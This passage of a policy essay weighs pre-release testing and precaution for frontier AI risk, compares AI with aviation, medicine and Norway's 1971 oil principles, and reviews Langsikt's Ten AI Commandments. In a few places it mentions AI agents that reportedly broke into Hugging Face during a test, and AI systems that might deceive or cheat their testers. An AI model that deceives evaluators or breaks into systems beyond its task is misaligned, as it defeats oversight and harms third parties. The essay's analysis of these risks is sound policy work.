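The case for mandatory testing therefore depends on how good the tests are, and any of the three tests in the table would satisfy a law that requires only testing before release. Expert support for testing also depends on test quality. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 62 and 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and between 70 and 86 percent agreed that risk assessments before release would be. But the paper notes that the survey assumed the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. The results therefore show that experts think good tests would help,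 but not that the available tests do. Only 7.9 percent of the specialists worked in industry, and the lead researcher worked for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization.

Nobody knows whether a real test for catastrophic risk is closer to 99% or 90% accurate, because there are no past catastrophes to check it against. Researchers can plant dangerous behaviour in a model and count how often testers find it, but planted behaviour may be easier to find than the real thing. Practical problems lower accuracy further. Behrens and Özcan point out that an outside organisation evaluating OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 did not have enough time to complete its tests.

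The example also treats p as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. In the example, if careful work that cost 50 could cut p from 1% to 0.01%, the value of release would rise from −901 to about +40. This is the best argument for limits on pace, because the work takes time.

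People disagree about how far care can reduce the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that they will do the same for much more capable ones. He adds that Amodei has to believe this, since Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. Amodei may still be right, but that dependence is a good reason not to take a developer's own estimate of p on trust.

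### What carries over from medicine and aviation

Regulators of aircraft and medicines already make decisions like this, in two different ways. Aviation regulators set a maximum level of risk. The American regulator uses a threshold of one critical-system failure per billion flight hours, according to Behrens and Özcan, and a manufacturer can't get an exemption by showing that its aircraft is especially useful.

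Medicines regulators compare risk with benefit instead. The American, Danish and Japanese agencies all ask whether a drug does patients more good than harm, so they can accept a side effect in a cancer treatment that they would never accept in a headache pill. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and then in trials on people. After the agency allows it on the market, doctors and companies keep reporting side effects, and the agency can change its decision.

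In both industries a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, the company has to prove that its product stays within the limit, and inspectors come back later to check. Behrens and Özcan found the reverse in AI in 2024: companies decided what was acceptable, and government institutes could test a model only if its developer let them. Nothing about the technology prevents governments from dividing the work as they do in aviation. But the methods that regulators use to estimate risk are much harder to transfer:

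- **Failure rates:** Nobody flies an aircraft for a billion hours to see whether it fails. Engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and the backups for each part. An AI model has no parts of this kind, and even its developers often don't fully understand how it works.
- **Trials:** A drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, and doctors can stop it. An AI catastrophe could harm people in other countries who never used the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them.
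- **Purpose:** An agency judges a drug for particular illnesses, and the patient who runs the risk also gets the benefit. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so there is no single benefit to compare with the risk, and the people who gain from it may not be the people in danger.
- **Behaviour during tests:** An aircraft doesn't fly differently because an inspector is on board. An AI system might deceive the people testing it, or try to cheat, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.
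- **Learning from accidents:** Governments tightened drug regulation after thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects, and the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only after several failures in the 1970s. They cannot learn this way from a harm that is irreversible on a very large scale.

A figure such as "one in a billion" would therefore mean little for a frontier model today, because nobody could check whether a developer had met it. The medical approach of gradual release and continued monitoring looks more useful, at least for harms that start small. It would do little to prevent a disaster on the first day of release, or inside the company before then.

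### Objections to precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precaution can itself cause harm, and that a strong version of the principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. If the minister blocks the model, some patients may die for lack of medicines it would have helped find. Amodei similarly writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments.

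Maximin has the same problem. The worked example assumed that holding the model back was perfectly safe. But holding it back might also carry a small chance of an equally large disaster, perhaps because a careless foreign company would then take the lead. In that case, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives the minister no reason to prefer either.

The usual reply is to limit precaution to catastrophic harm. Sunstein himself accepted a narrow version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments also account for the costs of preventing them. Stauffacher's proposal for AI would similarly limit binding rules to loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and governments could treat everything else as they liked.

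This answers the complaint about lost benefits fairly well, because most uses of AI would fall outside the rules. It is a less convincing answer to the objection that precaution can forbid every course of action. At the frontier, supporters of restrictions can warn that a model will escape control, while opponents can warn that a dictatorship will build it first. A minister who takes both fears seriously still has to compare their probabilities, which nobody knows.

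Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, most of them poorer ones, belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. He thinks they will reject binding rules that look like an attempt by rich countries to keep the technology for themselves, and he wants the rules to come with access to AI models and computing power. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restrictions. He acknowledges that many poorer countries feel they never got enough of that help.

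Other critics think talk of extreme risk draws attention away from current harm. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Finnish-Norwegian Call for this reason, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said the real problem is that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years, he argued, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

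The red lines organisers reply that present and future harms are part of the same problem. In a press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, they describe recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers". This reply is unlikely to satisfy the critics, who want politicians to treat those deaths as a problem in themselves rather than as a warning about something else.

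A better reply is that many of the same measures help with both. The specialists whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed judged each measure against four kinds of harm, including both discrimination and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release each had more than 60 percent support for all four. So a regulator who can inspect a model for dangerous biological knowledge could probably use the same access to check it for bias. Spielkamp's remedy also helps with both, since a hacking law that made developers liable for their agents would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. But the two still compete for ministers' time, and Spielkamp's point about delay still holds, because governments can enforce an existing law this year, while the institution that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders want to explore does not yet exist.

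## What is the Nordic model, and why did Norway's oil principles become a pattern for AI?

The Nordic model, found in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, combines universal welfare, organised labour relations, high public trust and an active state. Norway's oil policy grew out of the country's tradition of an active state. Langsikt, a Norwegian think tank, later modelled its Ten AI Commandments on the ten oil principles of 1971.

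### How the parts of the model work

Under universal welfare, everyone who lives in the country qualifies for services and benefits, whatever their income. A worker who loses her job keeps her health care and her children's nursery places. Middle-class families use the same hospitals and schools as everyone else, so they have a reason to vote for the high taxes that fund them.

Tripartite cooperation is regular bargaining and policy-making among the state, employers and trade unions. No Nordic country has a general minimum wage set by law. Unions and employers negotiate wages instead, and in Norway the manufacturing industries that compete abroad settle first, which guides other industries on what the economy can afford. Unions also have a say in how employers introduce new technology. In 1975, Norway's main union and employer confederations signed an agreement requiring companies to inform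 and consult workers about new computer systems. *Kunstig intelligens i kunnskapsarbeid og samspillet med den norske modellen* (Kamsvåg, Andersen and Landmark, 2025), written at the request of a confederation of graduates' unions, examines the same subject for AI in knowledge work.

Retraining and income support protect workers rather than their jobs. Two Swedish union economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, developed the reasoning for this approach around 1951. They argued that if every company has to pay the same wage for the same work, weak companies close and strong ones grow, so the state should help workers move from the weak companies to the strong ones. Norway replaces roughly 62 percent of an unemployed person's previous pay, up to a ceiling, and its employment service offers training.

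Public trust makes all this easier to run. In international surveys, more than 60 percent of people in the Nordic countries say that most people can be trusted, compared with well under half of Americans. A union that believes an employer's figures, for example, can settle without a strike. Scholars disagree about where this trust comes from. Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner argued in 2005 that universal programmes create it, while Andreas Bergh and Christian Bjørnskov argued in 2011 that trusting societies were the ones able to build large welfare states. If Bergh and Bjørnskov are right, other countries can't build the same trust by copying Nordic programmes.

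State ownership gives a government dividends and votes at shareholder meetings, in addition to the power it already has to regulate. The Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, more than half of the telecoms company Telenor and all of the power company Statkraft.

Prime Minister Støre drew on this model in a speech to researchers and school pupils in Oslo. In *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, Støre (2024) said Nordic countries can take on new technology "because we take care of people in the transition". He said Norway loses more than 300,000 jobs a year and gains more than 300,000 new ones. He also quoted a Swedish metalworkers' leader, who later became prime minister, as saying that he feared old technology, not new.

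The argument is plausible, because a union has less reason to oppose new machines if its members will get help finding other work. But the job figures don't prove it, because American companies also cut and create roughly a tenth of all jobs each year, with much less protection for the people who lose them.

The system also needs most displaced workers to find new jobs, because their taxes help to pay for it. Eirik Mofoss, Langsikt's managing director, told the Association of Nordic Engineers in *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026) that if this didn't happen, society would have to think much harder about how people find meaning and dignity outside traditional jobs. He also wants unions to bargain over how employers introduce AI and share the gains, since he doesn't think resistance alone will work.

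### How the countries differ

Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and the state makes up for this with generous benefits and retraining. Swedish law gives workers more protection against dismissal. About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union, compared with around two thirds in Denmark and Sweden. In those two countries, funds linked to the unions handle unemployment insurance, which gives people a reason to join. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are members of the European Union. Norway and Iceland are not, but they adopt many of its rules through the European Economic Area. Norway has much more public wealth than its neighbours because of oil.

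In 1990 the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen grouped the Scandinavian welfare states as "social democratic", in contrast to the liberal and conservative types he saw elsewhere. The Norwegian sociologist Lars Mjøset in effect replied with a 1992 article, *The Nordic Model Never Existed, but Does It Have a Future?* The countries have enough in common for the label to be useful in studying how workers cope with technology. It is less useful for predicting how a Nordic government will treat a foreign technology company, because that depends on ownership, EU membership and money, which are where the countries differ most.

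### The Ten Oil Commandments

In 1962, the American company Phillips Petroleum asked for exclusive rights to look for oil off Norway. The government refused, according to Lund's *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum* (2014). The government settled its sea borders with Britain and Denmark by 1965 and began to issue licences to groups of mostly foreign companies. In late 1969, Phillips and its partners found Ekofisk, a huge oil field under the North Sea.

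The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, gave the questions of principle to an enlarged industry committee. Its chair was Rolf Hellem, a Labour politician who had been a railway station inspector in the northern port of Narvik, according to Equinor's *The ten oil commandments*. He read almost everything available about oil, according to Gjerde, in *The 10 oil commandments*, and his committee travelled to Britain, the United States and Canada to study drilling, safety and petroleum law. On 7 June 1971 the committee published a long recommendation, which Hellem had summed up in ten points:

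1. Norway must supervise and control all activity on its continental shelf.
2. It should use its finds to depend as little as possible on others for crude oil.
3. New industry should grow out of petroleum.
4. Oil development must take account of existing industries, nature and the environment.
5. Companies must not flare (burn off) usable gas, except during short tests.
6. As a rule, companies must bring the petroleum ashore in Norway.
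7. The state should get involved at every suitable level and help to build a Norwegian oil industry.
8. It should set up its own oil company to look after its commercial interests.
9. Activity north of the 62nd parallel should suit the social and political conditions there.
10. Large finds could bring new tasks for Norwegian foreign policy.

The Storting passed the programme unanimously that summer, according to *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen, 2025), a history of the foreign experts who advised Norway. A year later the Storting set up the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate and the state oil company Statoil, now called Equinor. The Ministry of Industry, and from 1978 a separate petroleum ministry, made policy, the Directorate regulated the industry, and Statoil handled the commercial side. This division meant that the officials who checked the oil companies did not also have to make a profit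 from oil. Meland, in *The 10 oil commandments*, calls it "tripartite", referring to these three roles rather than to unions and employers.

Statoil had large privileges. From 1973 it usually received at least half of every new licence, and its partners paid Statoil's share of exploration costs. Mobil had to work with Statoil on the Statfjord field and eventually let it take over as operator. By the early 1980s Statoil was earning so much that the largest political parties agreed to move more than half of its stakes into direct state ownership, and the transfer took place in 1984.

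The oil fund came later still, in 1990, and the state adopted a spending rule for it in 2001, as Haraldsen (2026) recounts in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*. The rule limits what governments spend from the fund to roughly its expected return, so temporary oil income becomes a permanent source of money. Haraldsen writes that the fund's returns are now larger than the income from oil.

### What the principles caused, and what they did not

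The fifth point had the clearest effect. Because Statfjord's operators were not allowed to burn off the gas, they pumped it back into the reservoir until a pipeline was ready. This helped them recover more oil and let them sell the gas later.

The sixth point took longer to have an effect. A government committee found in February 1972 that a pipeline from Ekofisk to Norway would have to cross an underwater valley up to 372 metres deep, while the route to Teesside in England was never deeper than 92 metres. The government was unhappy with the finding, but in April 1973 the Storting let the oil go to Teesside and the gas to Emden in Germany, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Ekofisk committee reports*. In return, Phillips and its partners paid to ship some of the liquids back to Norway, where they supplied a new petrochemical plant. The requirement later influenced the decision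 to lay Statfjord's main gas pipeline across the valley to Norway. Haraldsen argues that Norwegian industry developed the technology because politicians had already set the goal. He is probably right that the goal helped, though it was government policy before Hellem's committee wrote it down.

Much of the rest of Norway's approach to oil was older too. Norway had passed an emergency law in 1906 to stop foreigners from taking over its waterfalls, and replaced it in 1917 with a concession law that still governed hydropower decades later, according to *Energy Policy in Norway* (1983). This tradition seems to have affected the first decisions about oil. World Oil (2016) reported that Denmark gave one consortium a monopoly over its whole continental shelf in the early 1960s, while Norway, used to protecting its fisheries and hydropower, was more careful.

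Even the state oil company wasn't Hellem's idea alone. The 1963 petroleum law already allowed the state to take a share, and Labour had proposed a state company in 1970. Oil-producing countries in the Middle East were also setting up state oil companies at the time. Thomassen shows that Hasan Zakariya, an Iraqi lawyer who had helped write the policy of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, advised Norway on how the state could share in licences. Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist at the Norwegian ministry, drafted the proposal to let Statoil drill and operate fields. But Thomassen is cautious about how much difference the two men made, because leading Labour politicians wanted an active state company before they heard from Al-Kasim.

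None of the ten points mentions tax or a savings fund, which are probably the parts of Norwegian oil policy that other countries admire most. In 1965 oil companies paid ordinary company tax of 41.8 percent and a royalty of 10 percent. The Storting added a special petroleum tax in 1975, which brought the tax rate on profits to 75.8 percent. By then OPEC's members had quadrupled the price of oil, so there was far more profit to tax. Lund notes that in the early decades the rates tended to follow the oil price.

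Norway was also lucky. It had a great deal of oil, and the price rose just as production was starting. Before the oil money arrived, it was one of the richest countries in the world, with a capable civil service and a long democratic tradition, so it could wait and bargain.

The successful policy also did not spread by itself to other natural resources. Researchers quoted in the blog post *Norway, the Once and Future Georgist Kingdom*, by Slime Mold Time Mold, found that the government had not applied its oil and hydropower rules to wind power, fish farming or the search for useful substances in living things, and argued that the public was missing out on the profits as a result. Norway has since introduced special taxes on fish farming and onshore wind, but only after companies had built large businesses under the old rules and could fight the change.

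The ten points therefore recorded an agreement that was already forming. They may also have helped it last, since every party had voted for them and later governments could argue about how to carry them out instead of whether to. This effect is hard to prove because we can't observe how Norwegian oil policy would have developed without them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Langsikt argues that Norway managed its oil relatively well because politicians reached a broad agreement early. Mofoss argues that AI and data need the same kind of early, broad agreement.

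The comparison works well for the size and distribution of the gains. Without state participation, a few foreign companies might have kept much of the profit from Norwegian oil, as a few may now do with AI. Haraldsen describes Norway's oil history as a search for the point in the value chain where the country could earn the most, and he wants the oil fund to pay for long-term AI investment at home. The fund, which by law invests abroad, already owns small stakes in most of the large listed technology companies, so Norwegians share in the gains but would also share in any crash. Haraldsen warns that the collapse of an AI bubble could cut the fund's value by up to 30 percent.

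Early agreement mattered for oil because the state found it hard to take back rights it had already granted. Statoil's compulsory share applied to new licences but not to Ekofisk, which Phillips and its partners already held. Something similar could happen with AI if hospitals and ministries come to depend on foreign models before anyone has settled the terms. Mofoss sees this dependence as a weakness even where the foreign product is cheap and good.

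But Norway could delay oil development. After the Ekofisk discovery, the ministry stopped awarding new exploration licences while officials studied other countries' approaches, and the oil stayed where it was. Norway can also delay its own use of AI, but not the development of new models in California or China.

The largest gap in the comparison between oil and AI is Norway's leverage over companies. Norway controlled the seabed, so any company that wanted the oil had to accept Norwegian terms. It does not license the companies that build frontier AI models, and they need very little that only Norway has. It can set conditions for public contracts, access to public data and data centres that want its cheap electricity. But a company that dislikes them can build in Sweden or do without the Norwegian market, which has fewer than six million people.

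OPEC's history may be a better guide here than Norway's. Thomassen explains that before the oil-producing countries acted together, the multinational companies could move production from one country to another or boycott a government that asked for too much. The companies producing oil in Iraq, for example, responded to higher port charges by pumping less. In 1968 OPEC's members agreed on a joint policy of national control, and their position improved. A small country's best chance of influencing AI companies is probably also to act with others. Støre said in 2024 that the EU's legislation was the most important part of AI regulation for Norway, which planned to introduce the same rules in parallel. Mofoss thinks that a single Nordic country is unlikely to build a frontier AI lab, but that several countries together could develop capable models and common standards.

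One lesson from oil does carry over to a country without a frontier developer. Al-Kasim had seen in Iraq that nationalising an oil field gave a government little power if only foreigners knew how to run it. He thought the state had to drill wells itself or it would lose touch with the industry. For AI, the state would need to employ people who can test a model without relying on its developer's account. In November 2026, Norway and the UK agreed to explore sharing good practice on testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This was only a statement of intent, and testers would still need developers to give them access.

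Oil was also easy to tax. Officials could measure each barrel at the wellhead and charge a royalty on its value. Norway gradually replaced royalties with taxes on profit, which have totalled 78 percent since 1992. Companies still come to Norway, partly because the state shares their losses. Under the system Lund described, a company could recover 78 percent of what it spent on a dry well.

An AI company has no wellhead in Norway, and the possible substitutes are all weaker:

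- Norway could tax AI companies' profits, but they book most of these in other countries.
- It could tax their sales to Norwegian customers. These are easier to measure, but the companies might simply raise their prices, and a tax on sales takes no account of costs. Lund makes the same complaint about oil royalties, which can make some barrels not worth extracting.
- It could tax data centres or their electricity. The buildings can't leave, but the next ones can go elsewhere, and most of the profit from a model doesn't go to the owner of the building it runs in.
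- It can tax Norwegian companies that become more profitable by using AI, as it already does. This raises money only if competition among AI developers leaves some of the gain with their customers.
- It can earn dividends and capital gains on the oil fund's shares.

The last two are the most realistic because they require no new power over foreign companies, but neither would give Norway anything close to 78 percent of the profits from AI.

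The comparison between oil and AI is weakest on severe risk. The ten oil points were mainly about sharing a gain among Norwegians, and the harms they covered, such as wasted gas and damage to nature, were ones Norway could limit on its own continental shelf. The greatest harm from oil turned out to be climate change, which crosses borders. Hellem's committee did not mention it, and few politicians anywhere would have in 1971, but Norway kept exporting oil long after the danger was clear. World Oil judged that Norway's policy succeeded "at least seen from a Norwegian perspective", which fairly describes what the principles were for.

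Severe AI risk would reach Norway from outside. The country could share the benefits of AI perfectly among its citizens and still suffer a pandemic that someone started with the help of a model trained abroad. Retraining and unemployment benefit would not help. Only the tenth oil point, on foreign policy, deals with matters beyond Norway, and it is the vaguest of them. In 2024 Støre said that even a small country should tell the larger powers that they have to cooperate on AI, and that he would take this message to China that week. When he and Stubb launched their Call two years later, he compared the institution they wanted to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects countries' nuclear sites under agreements with their governments.

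## What do the Nordic countries' own AI principles say, and what do they leave out?

Most Nordic texts on AI treat it as a resource to develop or as a technology that people need to be able to trust. Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments treat it mainly as a resource, focusing on how Norway can share the gains, secure the infrastructure and build its own expertise. The English summary does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, although Langsikt had warned the Norwegian government about biological weapons and unsafe advanced AI in 2023.

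### The Ten AI Commandments

Langsikt commissioned a group of 15 experts to write the commandments and published them with 44 specific policy recommendations. In the summary that ANE published, the experts ask for the following:

1. **Values:** AI and data should strengthen the Norwegian social model. Norway must adapt welfare, taxes and ownership so that people share the benefits broadly.
2. **Foreign policy:** Norway should be active on AI abroad and work more closely with its neighbours, the EU, international organisations and global alliances.
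3. **Public management:** An effective administration should foster security and trust. The state should help people and businesses to use AI, as well as regulating it.
4. **Physical infrastructure:** The state should give priority to AI infrastructure and protect the whole chain from power station to user, with regard for the climate and the environment.
5. **Data:** The government should spend more on collecting, managing and sharing selected datasets, and find an economic model that makes data pay for Norwegian society.
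6. **Digital infrastructure:** Everyone in Norway should have access to secure AI models trained on Norwegian data.
7. **Research:** Norway should have leading research groups, which means more money for research and higher education.
8. **Industry:** Companies need constructive regulation and access to capital. Foreign investors should bring expertise, jobs and local value.
9. **Public sector:** AI should make public services better and more efficient, so that the welfare state can keep providing them.
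10. **Citizens:** AI should give people a sense of purpose at work and in their free time, and support human judgement without replacing it. People should learn about AI from early education onwards.

The first of the 1971 oil points called for Norwegian supervision and control of all activity on the continental shelf. None of the AI commandments goes that far, partly because the companies developing frontier models are abroad. In the third commandment, the experts want the state to become more than "merely a regulator", although it doesn't yet regulate the development of those models. Foreign policy, which came last in 1971, is now second, probably also because the companies are abroad.

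The first commandment covers tax, which the oil points left out. An invented example, with tax rates close to Norway's in 2025, shows why tax matters for universal welfare. A company pays an employee 700,000 kroner a year. The state receives about 180,000 in tax from her and another 100,000 or so from her employer. The company then replaces her with an AI service that costs 300,000. Its profit rises by about 500,000, and the state takes 22 percent of that, or 110,000. Public income from the job falls from roughly 280,000 kroner to 110,000, and the state also has to pay her unemployment benefit until she finds other work. If she finds a job as good as the old one, the state comes out ahead. If many people like her don't find such jobs, Norway has to tax something else or own more of what is making the profit. The experts are right to put this first, but by writing only "taxes, and ownership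 structures" they leave open the hard choice between the two.

The sixth and ninth commandments also express the idea of universal welfare. The sixth says that everyone in the country should be able to use an AI model, much as they would a library or a clinic.

The fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth principles reflect the idea of an active state. The eighth is the closest to Norway's oil policy. From the late 1970s, foreign oil companies improved their chances of getting a licence if they paid for research in Norway. Norway has no such licence to offer AI companies.

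The government also compares data to oil. In *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a speech to Japanese and Norwegian businesses, the Norwegian government's speaker said that the country's "most valuable untapped asset is not oil" but its high-quality public data. The claim has some merit, since Norwegian public registers go back decades and cover nearly everyone, which few countries can match. But unlike oil, data can be copied by anyone who obtains it, so Norway can earn money from its data only if it controls access. The fifth commandment also calls for more sharing, and the experts don't explain in the summary how to do both.

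The third commandment is about public trust. The tenth, on learning throughout working life, comes nearest to organised labour, but unions, employers and wage bargaining do not appear in the ten as summarised. Their absence is surprising in a list meant to strengthen the Norwegian social model, though Mofoss did bring up unions and employers in his interview with ANE. The second commandment is what a small country has to do when others make the technology, and doesn't express any part of the Nordic model.

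Much of this matches what the government is already doing. In the speech to businesses, the speaker listed a new supercomputer, Olivia, with 17 times the country's previous capacity, and a forthcoming national language model. In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* (2026), a speech at the annual conference of NORA, a Norwegian network for AI research, the government's speaker said that the state had allocated 1.3 billion kroner to AI research centres and that Norway was investing in language models for "national sovereignty and control over our own data". A minister could therefore accept the sixth and seventh commandments without changing much, but accepting the first would require more change.

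### A compass instead of rules

Mofoss told ANE that AI develops faster than legislators and public institutions can follow, so detailed rules may be out of date almost as soon as politicians adopt them. Principles can still give direction after the technology has changed, which is why Langsikt calls the commandments a long-term compass. They are meant to change which questions a minister asks first, such as what Norway should build itself and what it can safely buy from others. They don't specify how much to spend on a programme.

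Mofoss wants politicians to treat AI as foreign, security and industrial policy as well as digitalisation policy. If a hospital trust wants to buy an American AI system that writes patient notes, works well and is cheaper than the alternatives, a minister who thinks of this only as digitalisation policy will sign the contract. A minister who takes the broader view will first ask what happens if the supplier raises its prices, or if a foreign government orders it to cut off the service. She may still buy the system, but she will probably want a backup.

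The commandments are less useful when they conflict. A large foreign data centre might bring investment and computing power, as the fourth and eighth commandments ask, but use electricity that the country needs for its climate policy, which the fourth also mentions. The experts don't rank the commandments. The oil points weren't ranked either, but officials in the new directorate and state company could choose between them. Langsikt is a think tank, and nobody is required to consult its commandments.

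Mofoss is right that a rule about a particular model will quickly become outdated. But some rules last longer, such as a duty to report serious accidents, which doesn't depend on how the technology works. Langsikt itself proposed something similar in 2023.

### What Langsikt told the government in 2023

Langsikt was then calling itself the Senter for langsiktig politikk, or Centre for Long-Term Policy. In November 2023 it sent the government advice on a new digitalisation strategy. In the Senter for langsiktig politikk's *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), the staff described three kinds of danger:

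- People could misuse AI to carry out advanced cyberattacks, develop chemical or biological weapons, or watch and manipulate others.
- AI systems could cause accidents by behaving in ways that nobody intended, for instance in critical infrastructure or nuclear weapons systems.
- AI could discriminate against vulnerable groups, disrupt jobs, weaken democracy and set off a destabilising race between states and companies.

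They added that many experts feared very serious consequences for humanity if AI systems became highly capable before people could make them safe. They reasoned that developers understand how they train a model but not how the finished model works. Most recent progress had come from adding data and computing power, and larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, so the gap between what people could build and what they understood was growing.

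Part of this argument was already contested at the time. The staff relied on research into "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, and that a finer measure showed steady improvement. The warning still holds, because even when test scores improve steadily, a developer may not know what the next model will be able to do for a criminal.

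The proposals were much closer than the commandments to the demands in the international texts on severe risk. Langsikt wanted a register of AI accidents, with public investigators examining the serious ones as they do plane and train crashes. It wanted the government to clarify when developers would have strict liability, meaning that a victim does not have to prove carelessness. It suggested considering a duty for providers to check who their customers are, and it wanted research funding for understanding AI models and making them safe. It also asked for a public inquiry into what AI means for security. Three years later the government appointed a fast-working expert group on a similar subject, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026), a press release from the digitalisation ministry.

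The staff did not think Norway could deal with the most powerful models alone. They pointed to proposals for a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce agreements. Støre himself made the comparison with the atomic energy agency in September 2026. Langsikt also wanted Norway to appoint an AI ambassador. Denmark had sent a "tech ambassador" to Silicon Valley in 2017.

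The staff were also enthusiastic about AI. They wrote that most uses carry little risk, and that awareness of the dangers must not stop Norway from benefiting. They wanted researchers to get health data more easily, and raised the idea of a market where people could be paid for the use of their data.

### Why severe risk is missing from the summary

In the commandments, the experts want the state to protect the chain from electricity production to the user, and to protect AI models according to their importance for society and national security. These measures protect AI systems from attack or failure, but they would do little to protect people from what an AI system does or what somebody does with it. The tenth commandment, on human judgement, and the phrase "safe frameworks" in the third come closest to addressing those risks.

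If an AI agent broke into a Norwegian hospital's computers during a test in California, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the 2023 proposals would give Norway an investigator, a place to record the accident and perhaps a claim against the developer. The commandments in the summary would give it better-protected computers and a more active foreign ministry, which are worth having but wouldn't explain how the break-in happened.

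Langsikt doesn't seem to have changed its mind. Axel Braanen Sterri, who works there, has continued to warn about risks from AI and is known for it in the press. The newspaper Morgenbladet ran a long feature on how afraid people should be of AI. In Digi.no's *Hvem får lov til å frykte KI?*, a commentator complained that the feature had presented Sterri and Langsikt as paid prophets of doom, and the AI researcher Inga Strümke as an ice queen who denied anything she couldn't prove. The commentator thought both portraits were unfair and wanted a calmer debate.

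The list's purpose is a more likely explanation. Langsikt hoped for broad political agreement, and parties that disagree about superintelligence can all support better research and public services. The 15 experts may also have had different views from the staff. Finally, the list was modelled on the oil points, which were about managing a valuable resource, so it was natural to ask who gets the money before asking what could go wrong.

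Sterri and a co-author, Raabe, had stressed the risks of AI models in critical infrastructure. *Norway Shouldn't Just Test AI Models*, a reply from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), argues that the country should build models as well. It describes models trained on Norwegian clinical texts, which a foreign company could not make without Norwegian health data and close work with doctors. It claims that specialised models like these are safer than general ones.

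This is plausible for the hospital. A model that only has to handle Norwegian patient records is easier to test, and the hospital depends less on a foreign supplier. But building it doesn't affect the frontier models that other people can use to attack the hospital. Norway would need to understand those models whether or not it had its own.

### Trust as the main concern

Norway had AI principles before Langsikt wrote its own. In its 2020 national strategy, the government adopted the seven principles of the European Commission's expert group. Under these principles, AI systems should respect human autonomy and control, be safe and technically robust, protect privacy, be transparent, treat people equally, and benefit society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for them. The strategy's chapter *Trustworthy AI* cites a 2017 World Economic Forum report that ranked AI among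 the emerging technologies with the greatest potential benefits and the greatest risks. The government concluded that people should keep discussing what kinds of AI development are responsible.

These principles suit a system that helps an official decide on a benefit claim, where the citizen can ask for reasons and the official can overrule the system. The principles are harder to apply to a frontier model, because even its developers may be unable to explain its outputs.

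The Norwegian government's *Introduction and summary* to the strategy also presents trust as a national advantage, putting high public trust in business and the state first in a list of Norway's strengths that includes digital skills and good registers. People who trust public agencies are more willing to let them use their data, and better data can lead to better services. But people can also trust an agency that doesn't deserve it. In October 2019, about three months before the strategy was published, the government admitted that the welfare agency had misapplied European rules for years and that courts had wrongly sent people to prison as a result. The mistake didn't involve AI, but lawyers, judges and officials had all relied on the agency's reading of the rules, and an automated system could spread the same kind of mistake faster.

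By 2026 the Norwegian government was making a stronger case for regulation. In its *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speaker told countries taking part in the G7's Hiroshima process that governance is "the condition for" innovation, not a burden on it. The speaker's example was the Data Protection Authority's sandbox, in which companies test real systems under supervision and the authority publishes the lessons. A small company can find out there whether its product is legal before spending years on it. The speaker also wanted online platforms to share responsibility for fraud, arguing that it helps to teach people to protect themselves but that someone also has to stop those who cause the harm.

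A regulatory sandbox works because the company wants the regulator's advice and because mistakes made during the test stay small. A frontier developer in another country has less reason to take part, and a dangerous mistake could happen during the test itself.

Nordic Innovation, the Nordic Council of Ministers' innovation organisation, set up an expert group to consider how the countries could use AI responsibly. *Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group* recommends a joint Nordic strategy, a Nordic centre for ethical and responsible AI, coordinated work on large language models for Nordic languages, better skills, and more openness about how sustainable the technology is. The recommendation on language models is the most concrete. Companies train most models largely on English, so a country with a small language may get a worse product. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, instead worked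 with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. This was quicker and cheaper than building a model, but it increased the dependence that worries Langsikt.

### Corporate power

Denmark's government started instead with the largest technology companies. In June 2022 it appointed an expert group on these "tech giants" for two years. The group's first 13 recommendations, in June 2023, dealt with the companies' business models, and the government decided to follow them. On 29 February 2024 the group presented another 13, on how these companies develop and use AI, according to Regeringens ekspertgruppe om tech-giganter's *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024).

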